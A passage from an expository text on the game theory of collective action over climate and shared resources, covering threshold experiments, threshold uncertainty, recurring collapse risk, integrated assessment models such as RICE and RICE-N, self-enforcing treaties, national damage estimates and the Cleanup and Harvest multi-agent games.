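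Not every experiment finds that people respond to the size of the risk. In *Collective Action and the Risk of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, groups shared a resource that could undergo a damaging shift if they overused it, with a probability of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The probability did not affect how often groups overused the resource. But groups more often agreed on a common plan at the start when the shift was certain or very likely, and groups that agreed were more likely to succeed. These results are roughly what one would expect if the obstacle is coordination.

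### A step or a slope

The coordination game at 90% depends on the sharp target. If each euro in the account instead lowered the risk by 0.75 percentage points, from 90% to zero at €120, the group would still do best by paying about €113. But each student would stop paying once the added protection for their own savings no longer made up for the euro spent. In the only equilibrium, each student pays €3.81. The account ends up with €23, the risk is still 73%, and each student expects €9.82 instead of about €20.

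With the same initial risk and the same cost of full protection, a group faces a coordination problem if contributions reduce the risk in one step and a free-rider problem if they reduce it gradually. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) analyse stable cooperation for any risk curve that declines with total contributions, and find that the curve's shape strongly affects whether a cooperative outcome is feasible. A sharp threshold helps because it can make every contribution decisive.

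### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A threshold can make a contribution decisive only if people know roughly where it is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding.

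If everyone buys 15 chips, each student ends with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each ends with €16. Both outcomes are equilibria. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, one member fell far short of their pledge. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain, equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The group still does best by eliminating the risk, which now takes 200 chips and leaves each student with €30. But within this range, one more chip lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip's ordinary return brings the total to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. Its private marginal gradient is therefore −€0.80, while its social marginal gradient is +€1.00. This puts the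 students back in a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is to buy nothing.

Groups bought an average of 77 chips in this version, compared with 151 when they knew the threshold. Only one group in ten reduced the probability of the loss at all, from 100% to 93%. When the size of the loss was also uncertain, three groups reduced the probability, the best of them to 80%. Students proposed higher targets than before, about 166 chips on average, but 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged. With a known threshold, 98% had contributed at least as much as they pledged.

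The model also implies an exact limit on how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Suppose that everyone else contributes enough to remove the risk completely. By withholding one expensive chip, a student saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the possible thresholds span a range of w chips, this also brings back a 1/w chance of losing €15. Full protection is therefore an equilibrium only if 15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line:

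| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups that removed the risk | Students who met their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The main change in outcomes comes between the second and third rows, as expected from the arithmetic. The six groups in the second row that didn't remove the risk still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the third and fourth rows suffered it. The number of groups that removed the risk fell from eight in the first row to four in the second. That difference is not statistically significant, but with ten groups in each version, only a large difference would be.

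This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that better climate science will make cooperation easier. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 did not get a single group to safety. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a real tipping point may come too late to act on. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports, from earlier experiments, that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when damage is only gradual.

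These games allow only one attempt, which may make uncertainty seem more harmful to cooperation than it is. Diekert (2015) studied a dynamic game in which users of a resource don't know what level of use would trigger a disastrous shift. Once they have tried a level without triggering the shift, they have no reason to search further and can stay at that level. Besides this cautious equilibrium, there is another in which everyone expects immediate depletion and so causes it. Users can still cooperate in this game without knowing the threshold, because they learn from experience that some levels are safe.

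### Benefits that arrive late

The students in these experiments received their money soon after playing, but protection against a real collapse may take decades to bring benefits. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes an experiment that varied the delay. Groups of six again had €40 each and a target of €120. If they reached it, each member was due another €45, and if they missed it, they had a high probability of losing that money. In one version the €45 arrived a day later, and in another after seven weeks. In a third, the experimenters spent it on planting oak trees, whose climate benefits would come decades later and go mostly to other people.

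None of the 11 groups in the oak-tree version reached €120, although one got to €116. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect. Jochem Marotzke, one of the experimenters, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection will work only if those who make the effort also get a short-term material benefit, for example by exporting climate-friendly technology.

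The versions test different things. When group members receive the €45 themselves, paying €20 each is worthwhile if pδ × 45 > 20, where p is the risk of losing the money and δ is the discount factor over the whole delay. If p is 90%, the group does better by not paying only if δ is below 0.49. Few people discount money that heavily over seven weeks, so a group that fails with that delay has probably failed to coordinate.

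With the oak trees, the six students earn nothing from the €20. A planner who counted only their earnings would not pay, so by that standard there is no dilemma among them. If the planner also counts the people who will benefit later, there is a serious conflict, but it is between the students and those people, who have no say in the game, so getting the students to trust each other would not resolve it.

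### A risk that returns every period

In all the experiments so far except the one with the shared resource, the danger occurs at most once. Suppose now that n parties use a resource that could collapse in any period. A safe period is worth v to each party, and a party that defects gets an extra c. Each defector also adds q/n to the probability that the resource collapses at the end of the period, so the probability is q if everyone defects. After a collapse, all parties get nothing forever.

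If all cooperate, the resource never collapses and each party's total payoff is v/(1 − δ). If all defect, each earns v + c per period, but there is a next period only with probability 1 − q, so the total is (v + c)/(1 − δ + δq). Cooperation is better for the group if

δqv > (1 − δ)c, or δ > c/(c + qv).

The planner never gains by choosing a mixture of cooperators and defectors, because the group's total either only rises or only falls as the number of defectors increases. With n = 5, q = 0.1 and c = v/2, this boundary is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Below it, even a planner accepts a 10% risk of collapse in every period. Jacquet recalls a similar result from 1973, when the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a private owner who discounts the future heavily enough may overexploit a resource even without rivals.

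Next, suppose that all the others cooperate. A lone defector gains c but raises the probability of collapse by only q/n, so the same calculation applies with q/n in place of q. Cooperating is better if

δ > c/(c + qv/n).

In the example, this is 0.5/0.52 = 0.96. The dilemma arises between 0.83 and 0.96, where the group would gain from protecting the resource but each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Above 0.96, universal cooperation is stable.

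Universal defection may be stable too. If the other four defect, they create an 8% risk of collapse in each period however the fifth party behaves, so the fifth has less of a future to protect. With everyone defecting, a party that holds back for one period gives up c and lowers the risk by q/n. This is worthwhile only if

δ(q/n)(v + c)/(1 − δ + δq) > c.

With the numbers above, δ would have to exceed 1.04, which is impossible. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium at every δ, and when δ is above 0.96, the players face a coordination game.

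The Schelling diagram shows the change. These are total payoffs with v = 1:

| Others who cooperate | δ = 0.9: cooperate | δ = 0.9: defect | δ = 0.98: cooperate | δ = 0.98: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.81 | 7.89 | 10.16 | 12.71 |
| 1 | 6.49 | 8.72 | 12.69 | 15.24 |
| 2 | 7.35 | 9.74 | 16.89 | 19.04 |
| 3 | 8.47 | 11.03 | 25.25 | 25.34 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 12.71 | 50.00 | 37.88 |

At δ = 0.9, defecting yields a higher payoff in every row. At δ = 0.98, cooperating yields a higher payoff only in the last row, so one party that can't be trusted is enough to make the others defect. Universal cooperation is worth almost four times as much as universal defection.

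As in the fishery, the outcome alone would not show which case applies. If everyone defects, the resource lasts ten periods on average, whether δ is 0.8, 0.9 or 0.98. At 0.8 the parties are doing what a planner would do, at 0.9 they are in a dilemma, and at 0.98 they have failed to coordinate. Short-sighted parties, whose true δ is 0.98 but who act as though it were 0.8, would leave the same record. The size of a fish stock gives some information about how heavily people are fishing, but this resource looks healthy until it collapses.

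The dilemma widens when more parties share the resource. With 50 parties instead of five, the planner's boundary stays at 0.83, while the boundary for stable cooperation rises from 0.96 to 0.996. The total risk q stays the same, but each party controls a smaller part of it. In the example with the firms, by contrast, extra parties moved only the planner's boundary.

The dilemma narrows if the parties can punish defection. So far, they respond only to whether the resource still exists. If they can also observe defections, they can make the kind of agreement that Cave studied among fishers. A defector then gets v + c once and, if the resource survives, faces universal defection from the next period on. With the same numbers, this threat sustains cooperation when δ is at least about 0.86, so only the interval from 0.83 to 0.86 remains a dilemma by the price of stability. The agreement depends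 on the parties noticing defections that usually have no visible effect on the resource.

Dangers that the parties can't control weaken the incentive to protect the resource. If an unrelated disaster would end everything with probability h per period, the parties should act as though their discount factor were δ(1 − h). At δ = 0.98, an outside risk of 2% is enough to make universal cooperation unstable, and above 15% even the planner stops protecting the resource. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related argument about human extinction. People who care about their descendants can't hedge against extinction by having children, so a higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient and weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. In the collapse example, this holds only for the outside risk h. A larger q, the part of the risk that the parties control, lowers both boundaries and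 makes protection more attractive.

### Recovery, and when cooperation dominates

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, analyse a fuller model in which the environment is either prosperous or degraded and can recover after a collapse. While the environment is prosperous, the actors play an ordinary public goods game, so each defector harms the others directly and, as in the example above, also adds to the risk of collapse. Every actor receives a fixed bad payoff m in the period of collapse and for as long as the environment stays degraded. The environment recovers with the same probability in each degraded period, whatever the actors do.

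Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, analyzes the two-actor version. Suppose cooperating means contributing 5 to a fund that multiplies contributions by 1.2 and splits the proceeds equally. Barring a collapse, each actor gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 2. The risk of collapse is 20% if both defect and 10% if one does.

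A lone defector gains 2 if there is no collapse, which has a probability of 90%, so the expected gain is 1.8. A collapse replaces a payoff of 1 with m in that period and in each later one until the environment recovers. If recovery has probability p per period, the discounted loss is

(1 − m)(1 + δp)/(1 − δ + δp).

The defector causes this loss with a probability of 10%. With m = −6 and p = 0.1, the expected loss is 1.3 at δ = 0.5, so defecting pays, and 4.0 at δ = 0.9, so it doesn't. The two are equal at δ = 0.65, and from there on mutual cooperation is stable. A similar calculation gives the point at which an actor does better by cooperating even with a defector. Barfuss's formulas give these boundaries:

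| Payoff when degraded (m) | Chance of recovery per period | Mutual cooperation stable from | Cooperation best whatever the other does from |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 10% | δ = 0.65 | δ = 0.91 |
| −6 | 50% | δ = 0.88 | never |
| −4 | 10% | δ = 0.78 | never |
| −0.5 | 10% | never | never |

Between the two boundaries, the game is a coordination game. Barfuss Lab's published code, *Ecological Public Good*, includes one such case, with m = −4 and δ = 0.9, where the payoffs within a period form a prisoner's dilemma but the game as a whole does not. Beyond the second boundary, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, a situation Barfuss and colleagues call a comedy of the commons.

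The five-party example seems to lack a comedy only because defecting there is so lucrative. If c is v/5 instead of v/2, universal defection stops being an equilibrium at δ = 0.98. Direct harm between the actors isn't essential either, since Barfuss, Donges and Bethge find a similar variety of incentives in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, where the actors affect each other only through a shared environment.

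The bottom row of the table shows that if a collapse is mild enough, free-riding remains the better choice even for actors who value the future almost as much as the present. Quick recovery has a similar effect because it makes a collapse less harmful. Unlike in the collapse example, a planner would choose protection however low δ is, because mutual cooperation here is better than mutual defection within each period, and any harm from a collapse adds to the case for cooperation.

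Large groups need a far worse threat to sustain cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues find that as the group grows, the critical impact of collapse divided by the number of actors approaches a constant that doesn't depend on how much the fund multiplies contributions. This is because an actor in a large group gets back very little of its own payment, so defecting saves nearly the whole contribution while adding only a tiny risk of collapse. At δ = 0.9, with the other numbers unchanged, mutual cooperation between two actors is stable if m is below about −2.1. With 100 actors, each of whom would save 5 by defecting, m must be below about −430.

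Disagreement about the danger can also undo cooperation. At δ = 0.8, an actor who believes m is −6 will cooperate if the other actor does. One who believes it is −0.5 will defect regardless, so the first does better by defecting too. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why polarised beliefs about climate change threaten international agreements.

All these boundaries assume Markov strategies, so actors who could punish each other might cooperate at a lower δ. The model also assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that the chance of recovery doesn't depend on what actors do after a collapse. The recovery assumption fits some ecosystems better than others.

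### From boundaries to behaviour

In the coordination region, the payoffs alone don't determine the outcome. In *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*, Barfuss (2025) studies actors that learn by trial and error in an environment of this kind. They can end up cooperating or defecting depending on where they start, and learning can seem almost finished before behaviour changes abruptly. The outcome also depends on history. With m = −6 and slow recovery, two defectors whose δ gradually rises have no reason to change until it passes 0.91. Once they are cooperating, they can continue as δ falls, until it drops below 0.65. At δ = 0.8, players can therefore either cooperate or defect in the same game, so one set of trained agents that defect would not prove that cooperation is unstable.

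Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026), in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, tried to infer the type of game from historical carbon dioxide emissions. They modelled the world as two blocs that learn how much to defect, treated emissions as proportional to total defection, and fitted several games to data for 1850–2022. The prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, in which each side would rather give way than have both defect, generally fitted well. The stag hunt did not, and Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that climate change is more likely a free-rider problem than a failure of coordination.

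The result depends largely on how the model measures defection. Emissions in 1850 were a tiny fraction of today's, so the model has to start with both blocs cooperating almost fully. In a stag hunt, blocs that start this way usually learn to keep cooperating, and their emissions stay low. Only a game with a temptation to exploit cooperators readily produces the historical rise. But industrialisation would have raised emissions even in a world with a single owner, and the model counts that growth as defection too, because it holds emissions per unit of defection constant over the whole period.

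## Countries deciding how much carbon to cut

Past emissions can't show what each country would have gained by emitting less. A more direct test compares the cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide with the damage the ton would do. The social cost of carbon is the present value of that damage worldwide, and a country's domestic cost of carbon is the part that falls on that country.

A government that cares only about its own residents will take any measure that costs less per ton than the domestic cost, while a planner will take any that costs less than the social cost. If the social cost is D and the country bears a share s of it, the dilemma covers measures whose cost c lies in the range

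sD < c < D.

With a social cost of $200 a ton and a country that bears 10% of it, private and collective interests conflict over measures costing between $20 and $200 a ton. A measure at $80 spares the world $200 of damage but spares the country paying for it only $20. A measure at $10 is worth taking for the country's own benefit, and one at $300 isn't worth taking even for the world as a whole. The five firms faced the same kind of range, but there the benefit varied instead of the cost. Countries' shares of the damage also needn't be equal, so the same measure can be worth its cost to a large country but not to a small one.

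### What moves the two ends

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so its social cost depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose a ton does d dollars of damage in its first year and the yearly damage grows with the economy at a rate g. Then

D = d/(1 − δ(1 + g)),

as long as δ(1 + g) is below 1. With d = $2.12 and g = 2%, D is $200 at δ = 0.97 and $102 at δ = 0.96. Taking one hundredth off the discount factor roughly halves both ends of the interval, to $10 and $102. A measure costing $150 is then no longer worth taking. One costing $15, which the country would have taken for its own sake, becomes part of the dilemma.

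The ends of the range move together only if governments and the planner use the same discount factor. If everyone's true δ is 0.97 but governments act as though it were 0.96, they also skip measures costing between $10 and $20 that would benefit their own country. Those failures come from short-sightedness rather than conflict among countries, which begins only at $20.

The damage function, which converts warming into lost output, also sets the level of both ends, and its shape determines how other countries' cuts affect a country's own incentive to cut. If damage rises in proportion to emissions, a country's best cut is the same whatever the others do. If it rises with the fourth power of warming, as one recent simulation assumes, an extra hundredth of a degree does 3.4 times as much harm at 3°C as at 2°C. A domestic cost of $20 in a world heading for 3°C would then fall to about $6 if other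 countries held warming to 2°C, so their effort weakens the country's own reason to act. A sharp threshold can instead strengthen that reason by making each contribution decisive, as in the €120 game.

### RICE: putting numbers on the game

Economists usually estimate these costs with integrated assessment models, which couple a model of the economy to a model of the climate. William Nordhaus's 1992 model, DICE, treats the world as one economy with one decision maker, so it can compute the planner's solution but includes no dilemma between countries. Nordhaus and Yang introduced a regional version, RICE, in 1996.

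In each period, a RICE region divides its output between consumption and investment and decides what fraction of its emissions to prevent. The remaining emissions add to a shared stock of carbon, which warms the planet and lowers every region's output. To calibrate such a model, economists take capital, population and productivity from national statistics, and carbon intensity from observed emissions per dollar of output. They take the cost of each further cut from technology studies and the temperature response from larger climate models. The damage function is much less settled, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The discount factor is partly an ethical choice.

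Nordhaus and Yang found that regions cut emissions far more under cooperation than in the noncooperative equilibrium, but that high-income regions may be the main losers from cooperation. The symmetric games don't have this complication. When rich regions lose from general cooperation, the game is a social dilemma only if the winners compensate them.

If RICE's planner maximized a plain sum of utilities, it would have a reason to shift income from rich regions to poor ones regardless of climate change. Nordhaus and Yang therefore weighted the regions to remove that reason. Different weights would lead to different "optimal" cuts.

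*How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) treats RICE as a dynamic game and compares the cooperative temperature path with a Nash equilibrium in which each region commits to a complete plan at the start. Unlike in the fish war, these commitments don't remove the conflict, because each region's emissions directly harm the others.

The lower end of the interval also depends on how many regions the modeller divides the world into. If regions share a social cost of $200 equally, the domestic cost for each is about $17 with 12 regions (the number in Nordhaus's 2010 version of RICE), about $7 with 27, and about $3.50 with 57. A model with many small regions will therefore show more free-riding than one that treats the European Union as a single actor, even if the two are otherwise identical.

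### Treaties without an enforcer

No authority can force sovereign countries to keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties they would keep without being forced. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, after the other members adjust their cuts.

Take ten identical countries, each emitting a billion tons a year and bearing a tenth of the $200 social cost. Each can avoid its first ton for nothing and its last ton for $200, and the cost rises steadily in between. A country on its own cuts 10%, at which point the next ton costs $20. A planner would have every country cut 100%. Treaty members maximise their joint payoff, so with k members each cuts until the next ton costs k × $20. These are the yearly gains over a world in which nobody cuts anything:

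| Treaty members | Cut by each member | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $19 billion |
| 2 | 20% | $20 billion | $23 billion |
| 3 | 30% | $23 billion | $31 billion |
| 4 | 40% | $28 billion | $43 billion |
| 9 | 90% | $83 billion | $163 billion |
| 10 | 100% | $100 billion | – |

If all ten countries join the treaty, each gains $100 billion, but a member would gain $163 billion by leaving because each of the other nine would still cut its emissions by 90%. A member of a four-country treaty would also leave, gaining $31 billion instead of $28 billion. A stable treaty can have at most three members, and even then each is indifferent between staying and leaving. The three-country treaty raises the average cut from 10% to 16% and captures about 12% of the added gains from full cooperation. The limit stays at three no matter how many identical countries there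 are.

Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating. He reached a similar conclusion for countries that meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Patience should help, as it did in the fishery, but countries that punish a defector by emitting more also harm themselves and would do better to forgive.

Trade penalties could change this. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* distinguishes two kinds. A government can tax the carbon in its imports on its own, or several governments can form a climate club and use joint trade penalties to push reluctant countries to cooperate. In the example, any penalty above $63 billion a year would make the ten-country treaty stable, as long as the members actually imposed it.

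### RICE-N: regions that learn and negotiate

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning represent the regions of RICE. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, gives the number of regions as 27. The regions are fictitious, but their parameters are fitted to World Bank data. Every five years, each region sets its savings, mitigation rate, imports and tariffs, and its reward is the utility of its consumption per person.

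The regions can negotiate before they act. In Bilateral Negotiation, each region proposes two mitigation rates to every other region, one that it promises and one that it requests in return. In Basic Club, a region proposes a single rate, and the regions that accept it form a club with a minimum rate and charge tariffs on regions that mitigate less. Under either protocol, a region must mitigate at least as much as the highest rate it has accepted. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, report that both protocols slow warming significantly with a minor drop in production and spread the cost of the cuts more evenly.

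Basic Club came from an entry by Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023, *AI4GCC*) to a competition built around RICE-N. In their simulations, warming over a century was 4.43°C without negotiation and 2.09°C with the club, but the simulator prevented regions from breaking their commitments. When regions could accept a target and then ignore it, warming came to 3.20°C. Nearly half of the improvement thus depended on enforcement that real countries don't have.

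The rule that holds each region to the highest rate it accepts could also produce large cuts without any strategy. Suppose a region receives 26 proposals, each a random rate from 0 to 9, and accepts each with a probability of one half. It would have to mitigate at a rate of 8 or 9 in more than nine rounds out of ten. Trained agents don't act at random, but a comparison with untrained ones would show how much of the cooperation comes from the rule. Wozny and colleagues warn that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect rewards as expected, which makes it hard to attribute the cuts to tariffs.

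The costs in their simulation also differed between regions. Across 40 runs of the version that allowed defection, regions with carbon-intensive economies paid far more to cut emissions (a correlation of 0.94 between carbon intensity and cost), and regions with less capital paid slightly more (−0.26 between capital and cost). Wozny and colleagues therefore recommend returning the tariff revenue to developing countries.

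*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the tariff-backed club self-sustaining in the configurations tested. It also notes that Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the learners reach any particular equilibrium, and that learning, unlike a conventional solution of RICE, doesn't guarantee an optimal result. One could test the club's stability by freezing the policies of 26 regions and retraining the remaining one to see whether it leaves.

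There is a further reason for caution. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) tries the competition's learning algorithms on a much simpler game. Region i chooses a mitigation rate μᵢ between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

1 − γμᵢ² − 2βN + 2β(μ₁ + … + μ_N),

where N is the number of regions, γ sets the cost of mitigation and β the damage. A region on its own chooses μ = β/γ, while a planner chooses Nβ/γ, or 1 if that is smaller. With β/γ = 0.1 and N = 10, this is the ten-country example again. Conditional commitments, under which each region's promise depends on the others', should make the best outcome reachable. Yet with only two players, the algorithms ended about halfway between that outcome and the one without agreement. A shortfall among 27 learning regions could likewise come from the learning as well as from the incentives.

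### Testing for the temptation to defect

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not model a social dilemma. It compares learning agents with RICE50+, a 57-region model in which a single agent maximises social welfare. According to the *Survey*, the learning regions all share one team reward, made up of global temperature and global output. Because neither model gives regions interests of their own, the results bear on fairness between regions but not on free-riding.

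Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) do test for it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*. They added negotiation to the environment from *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which a neural network quickly approximates a detailed climate model. Every year from 2016 to 2085, four identical countries each choose how much effort to put into energy, methane and land use. Each can also invest in prevention, which reduces only that country's damage.

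Before looking at what the agents learned, one can ask whether defection pays. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues fixed all four countries at the same effort and then lowered the effort of one. Because the countries are identical, the defector suffers the same extra damage as each of the others. Adding that damage to the defector's net gain gives the cost it saved, and from this follows the return on the mitigation it gave up:

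| Climate damage | Defector's gain | Loss to each other country | Own return per unit of cost | Group return per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| High | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2.3 |

A dilemma requires a country's own return to be below 1 and the group's return to be above 1. All three cases qualify, though the low-damage case only barely does because its group return is just above 1. The returns in the last two columns are rough because they come from small differences between rounded rewards, and they describe a single step away from a single policy. Still, they show where each case falls within the interval, which can't be determined from the temperatures alone.

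Without penalties, agreements did little to change behaviour, and the learned policies earned less in total than equal effort did at every damage level. With high damage, every learning country did worse than the three victims in the defection test. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues attribute the shortfall to free-riding. The test supports free-riding as a cause but doesn't establish how much of the shortfall it explains. With high damage, the group fell short by 15 to 20 units, while a lone defector gained only 0.29, and nobody computed the equilibrium that would separate free-riding from poor learning.

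At medium damage, a low penalty for breaking methane commitments raised the total reward from between −89.5 and −88.2 to between −85.9 and −85.1, although countries still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty ended the violations and kept the gain. Under a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious commitments, some accepted none at all, and the total fell to between −88.5 and −85.7. The totals under the low and medium penalties were also better than the −87.1 from equal effort, so equal effort was not the planner's optimum and understates what the countries could have achieved. Each setting had only three training runs.

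### Would large countries gain by acting alone?

All these models assume that a country's own share of the damage is too small to justify deep cuts. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, revised and published in 2026), Bilal and Känzig estimate that a permanent 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by more than 20%, compared with 1–3% in earlier work. They put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton.

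The difference comes from which temperatures they use. Earlier studies compared countries that had an unusually hot year with countries that didn't, which filters out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead tracked GDP after years when the whole planet was warmer than its trend. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a 1°C global shock was followed by a decline in world GDP per head that peaked at 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. The warming from such a shock partly fades, so a permanent 1°C rise does more harm. Global shocks also predict droughts, storms and extreme heat and rain much better than local shocks do, and these extremes account for about half of the effect. When Bilal and Känzig used local temperature in the same model, the social cost of carbon was only $149.

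In a companion paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) put the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a ton for the United States and $216 for the European Union. They conclude that each would gain by cutting its emissions by more than 80% on its own.

The American social cost of carbon is between a sixth and a fifth of the global one, depending on which global estimate is used. Policies to cut emissions cost about $80 a ton on average. At a global social cost of $149 a ton, the American share would be $25 to $30, so the average policy would be worthwhile for the world but not for the United States alone. It pays for the United States alone once the global social cost passes roughly $400 to $480. The central estimate is far above that range, but the 95% confidence interval runs from $399 to $2,015, so its lower end is at or just below the threshold.

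Even if the central estimate is right, the dilemma remains but applies to different measures. For the United States, it would cover those costing between $226 and $1,200, which include the most expensive part of decarbonization. A country must bear nearly 7% of the global damage for the domestic benefit of an $80 measure to cover its cost. If damage is roughly proportional to GDP, only the United States, China and the European Union bear that large a share.

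The most serious objection is that the data contain little variation in global temperature. Sixty years provide only sixty annual global temperatures, however many countries are included, so a world recession that happens to follow a warm year can look like climate damage. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, excluded El Niño and volcanic eruptions in one check, and found similar effects in a 43-country sample going back to 1860. These checks help address the risk of coincidence, but they do less to justify extrapolating from a few warm years to decades of foreseeable warming, because people may adapt. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their method captures adaptation imperfectly.

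The estimates also imply that world GDP per head would now be more than 20% higher without the warming since 1960. Bilal and Känzig argue that nobody noticed the loss because it built up slowly and ordinary economic fluctuations hid it.

Bilal and Känzig's estimates have changed between versions. Lazarus (2024), discussing an early draft in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, compared its social cost of carbon of $1,056 a ton with an official American estimate of $51 and an influential academic one of $185. The November 2024 draft gave $1,367 and a 12% loss of GDP per degree. The current version has a larger GDP loss but a smaller social cost than that draft. The social cost also depends on the discount rate. It exceeds $2,500 at rates close to 1%, and its lowest value across plausible rates and warming scenarios is about $370, again near the American break-even point. The EDHEC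 Climate Institute recommends examining the findings with methodological care instead of dismissing them as an outlier, which seems right for a result that rests on one new source of variation.

### Conflict within countries

If Bilal and Känzig are right, the United States and the European Union are passing up cuts that would pay for themselves, and free-riding can't explain why. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) had already argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that climate policy depends mainly on who wins and loses within each country. Owners of coal mines and oil fields and their workers stand to lose a lot, so they resist, while the benefits of a stable climate are spread thinly over everyone else.

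Aklin and Mildenberger drew on quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence. They read the theory as predicting that governments will make their own cuts depend on those of others, and will do little unless a treaty restrains free-riders. Governments have often adopted climate policies regardless of what others did and without such a treaty.

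Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the evidence can't count against those models. The ten-country example supports this. Every country there cuts 10% without a treaty, whatever the others do. The only free-riding is their failure to cut the other 90%, which would benefit the group. If the damage function rose steeply, countries would even cut less when others cut more.

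This protects the theory from being refuted by the policies that governments adopt, but those policies can no longer confirm it either. The title of *Reply* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2023) still refers to a "persistent absence" of empirical evidence for free-riding. A sharper test would use the condition itself. If free-riding is the main obstacle, countries that bear a larger share of the damage should accept more expensive cuts, and credible news of greater domestic damage should make a government do more. If domestic losers are the main obstacle, neither the share of damage nor such news should have much effect while those losers keep their influence.

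Some evidence on reciprocity comes from public opinion. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries for *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*. A country's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy in other countries only if the pledge was unconditional. This counts against making cuts conditional in order to win cuts from others, although public support may not lead to a change in policy.

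The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Suppose the American government gives a dollar lost by the fossil fuel industry three times the weight of a dollar gained by the public, and the industry bears the whole cost of a measure that cuts carbon for $80 a ton. The government then treats the cost as $240 a ton, which exceeds the domestic cost of $226, and rejects the measure even though it would benefit the United States overall. A world government with the same bias would compare $240 with the global social cost of $1,200 and adopt the measure, so the division into countries still matters. If the global social cost were $149, the biased world government would reject the measure too, and a treaty among similarly biased governments would not lead to its adoption.

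## Cleanup and Harvest: testing for a dilemma with trained agents

An economist can test for a dilemma between countries by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cut prevents. This is harder in a simulation where agents take a thousand small steps around a map, because nobody can write down what a whole strategy will earn. Researchers therefore train agents and use them to estimate a Schelling diagram. Much of this work uses two simple games, Cleanup and Harvest, which Hughes and colleagues studied in 2018.

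### The two games

In both games, five agents share a grid, see only the area around themselves, and earn 1 for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field some distance from a river. On each step there is a 50% chance that more waste appears in the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Agents can remove waste, but they have to leave the field to do it. In Harvest, nothing needs cleaning, but an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby:

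| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0% | Never regrows |

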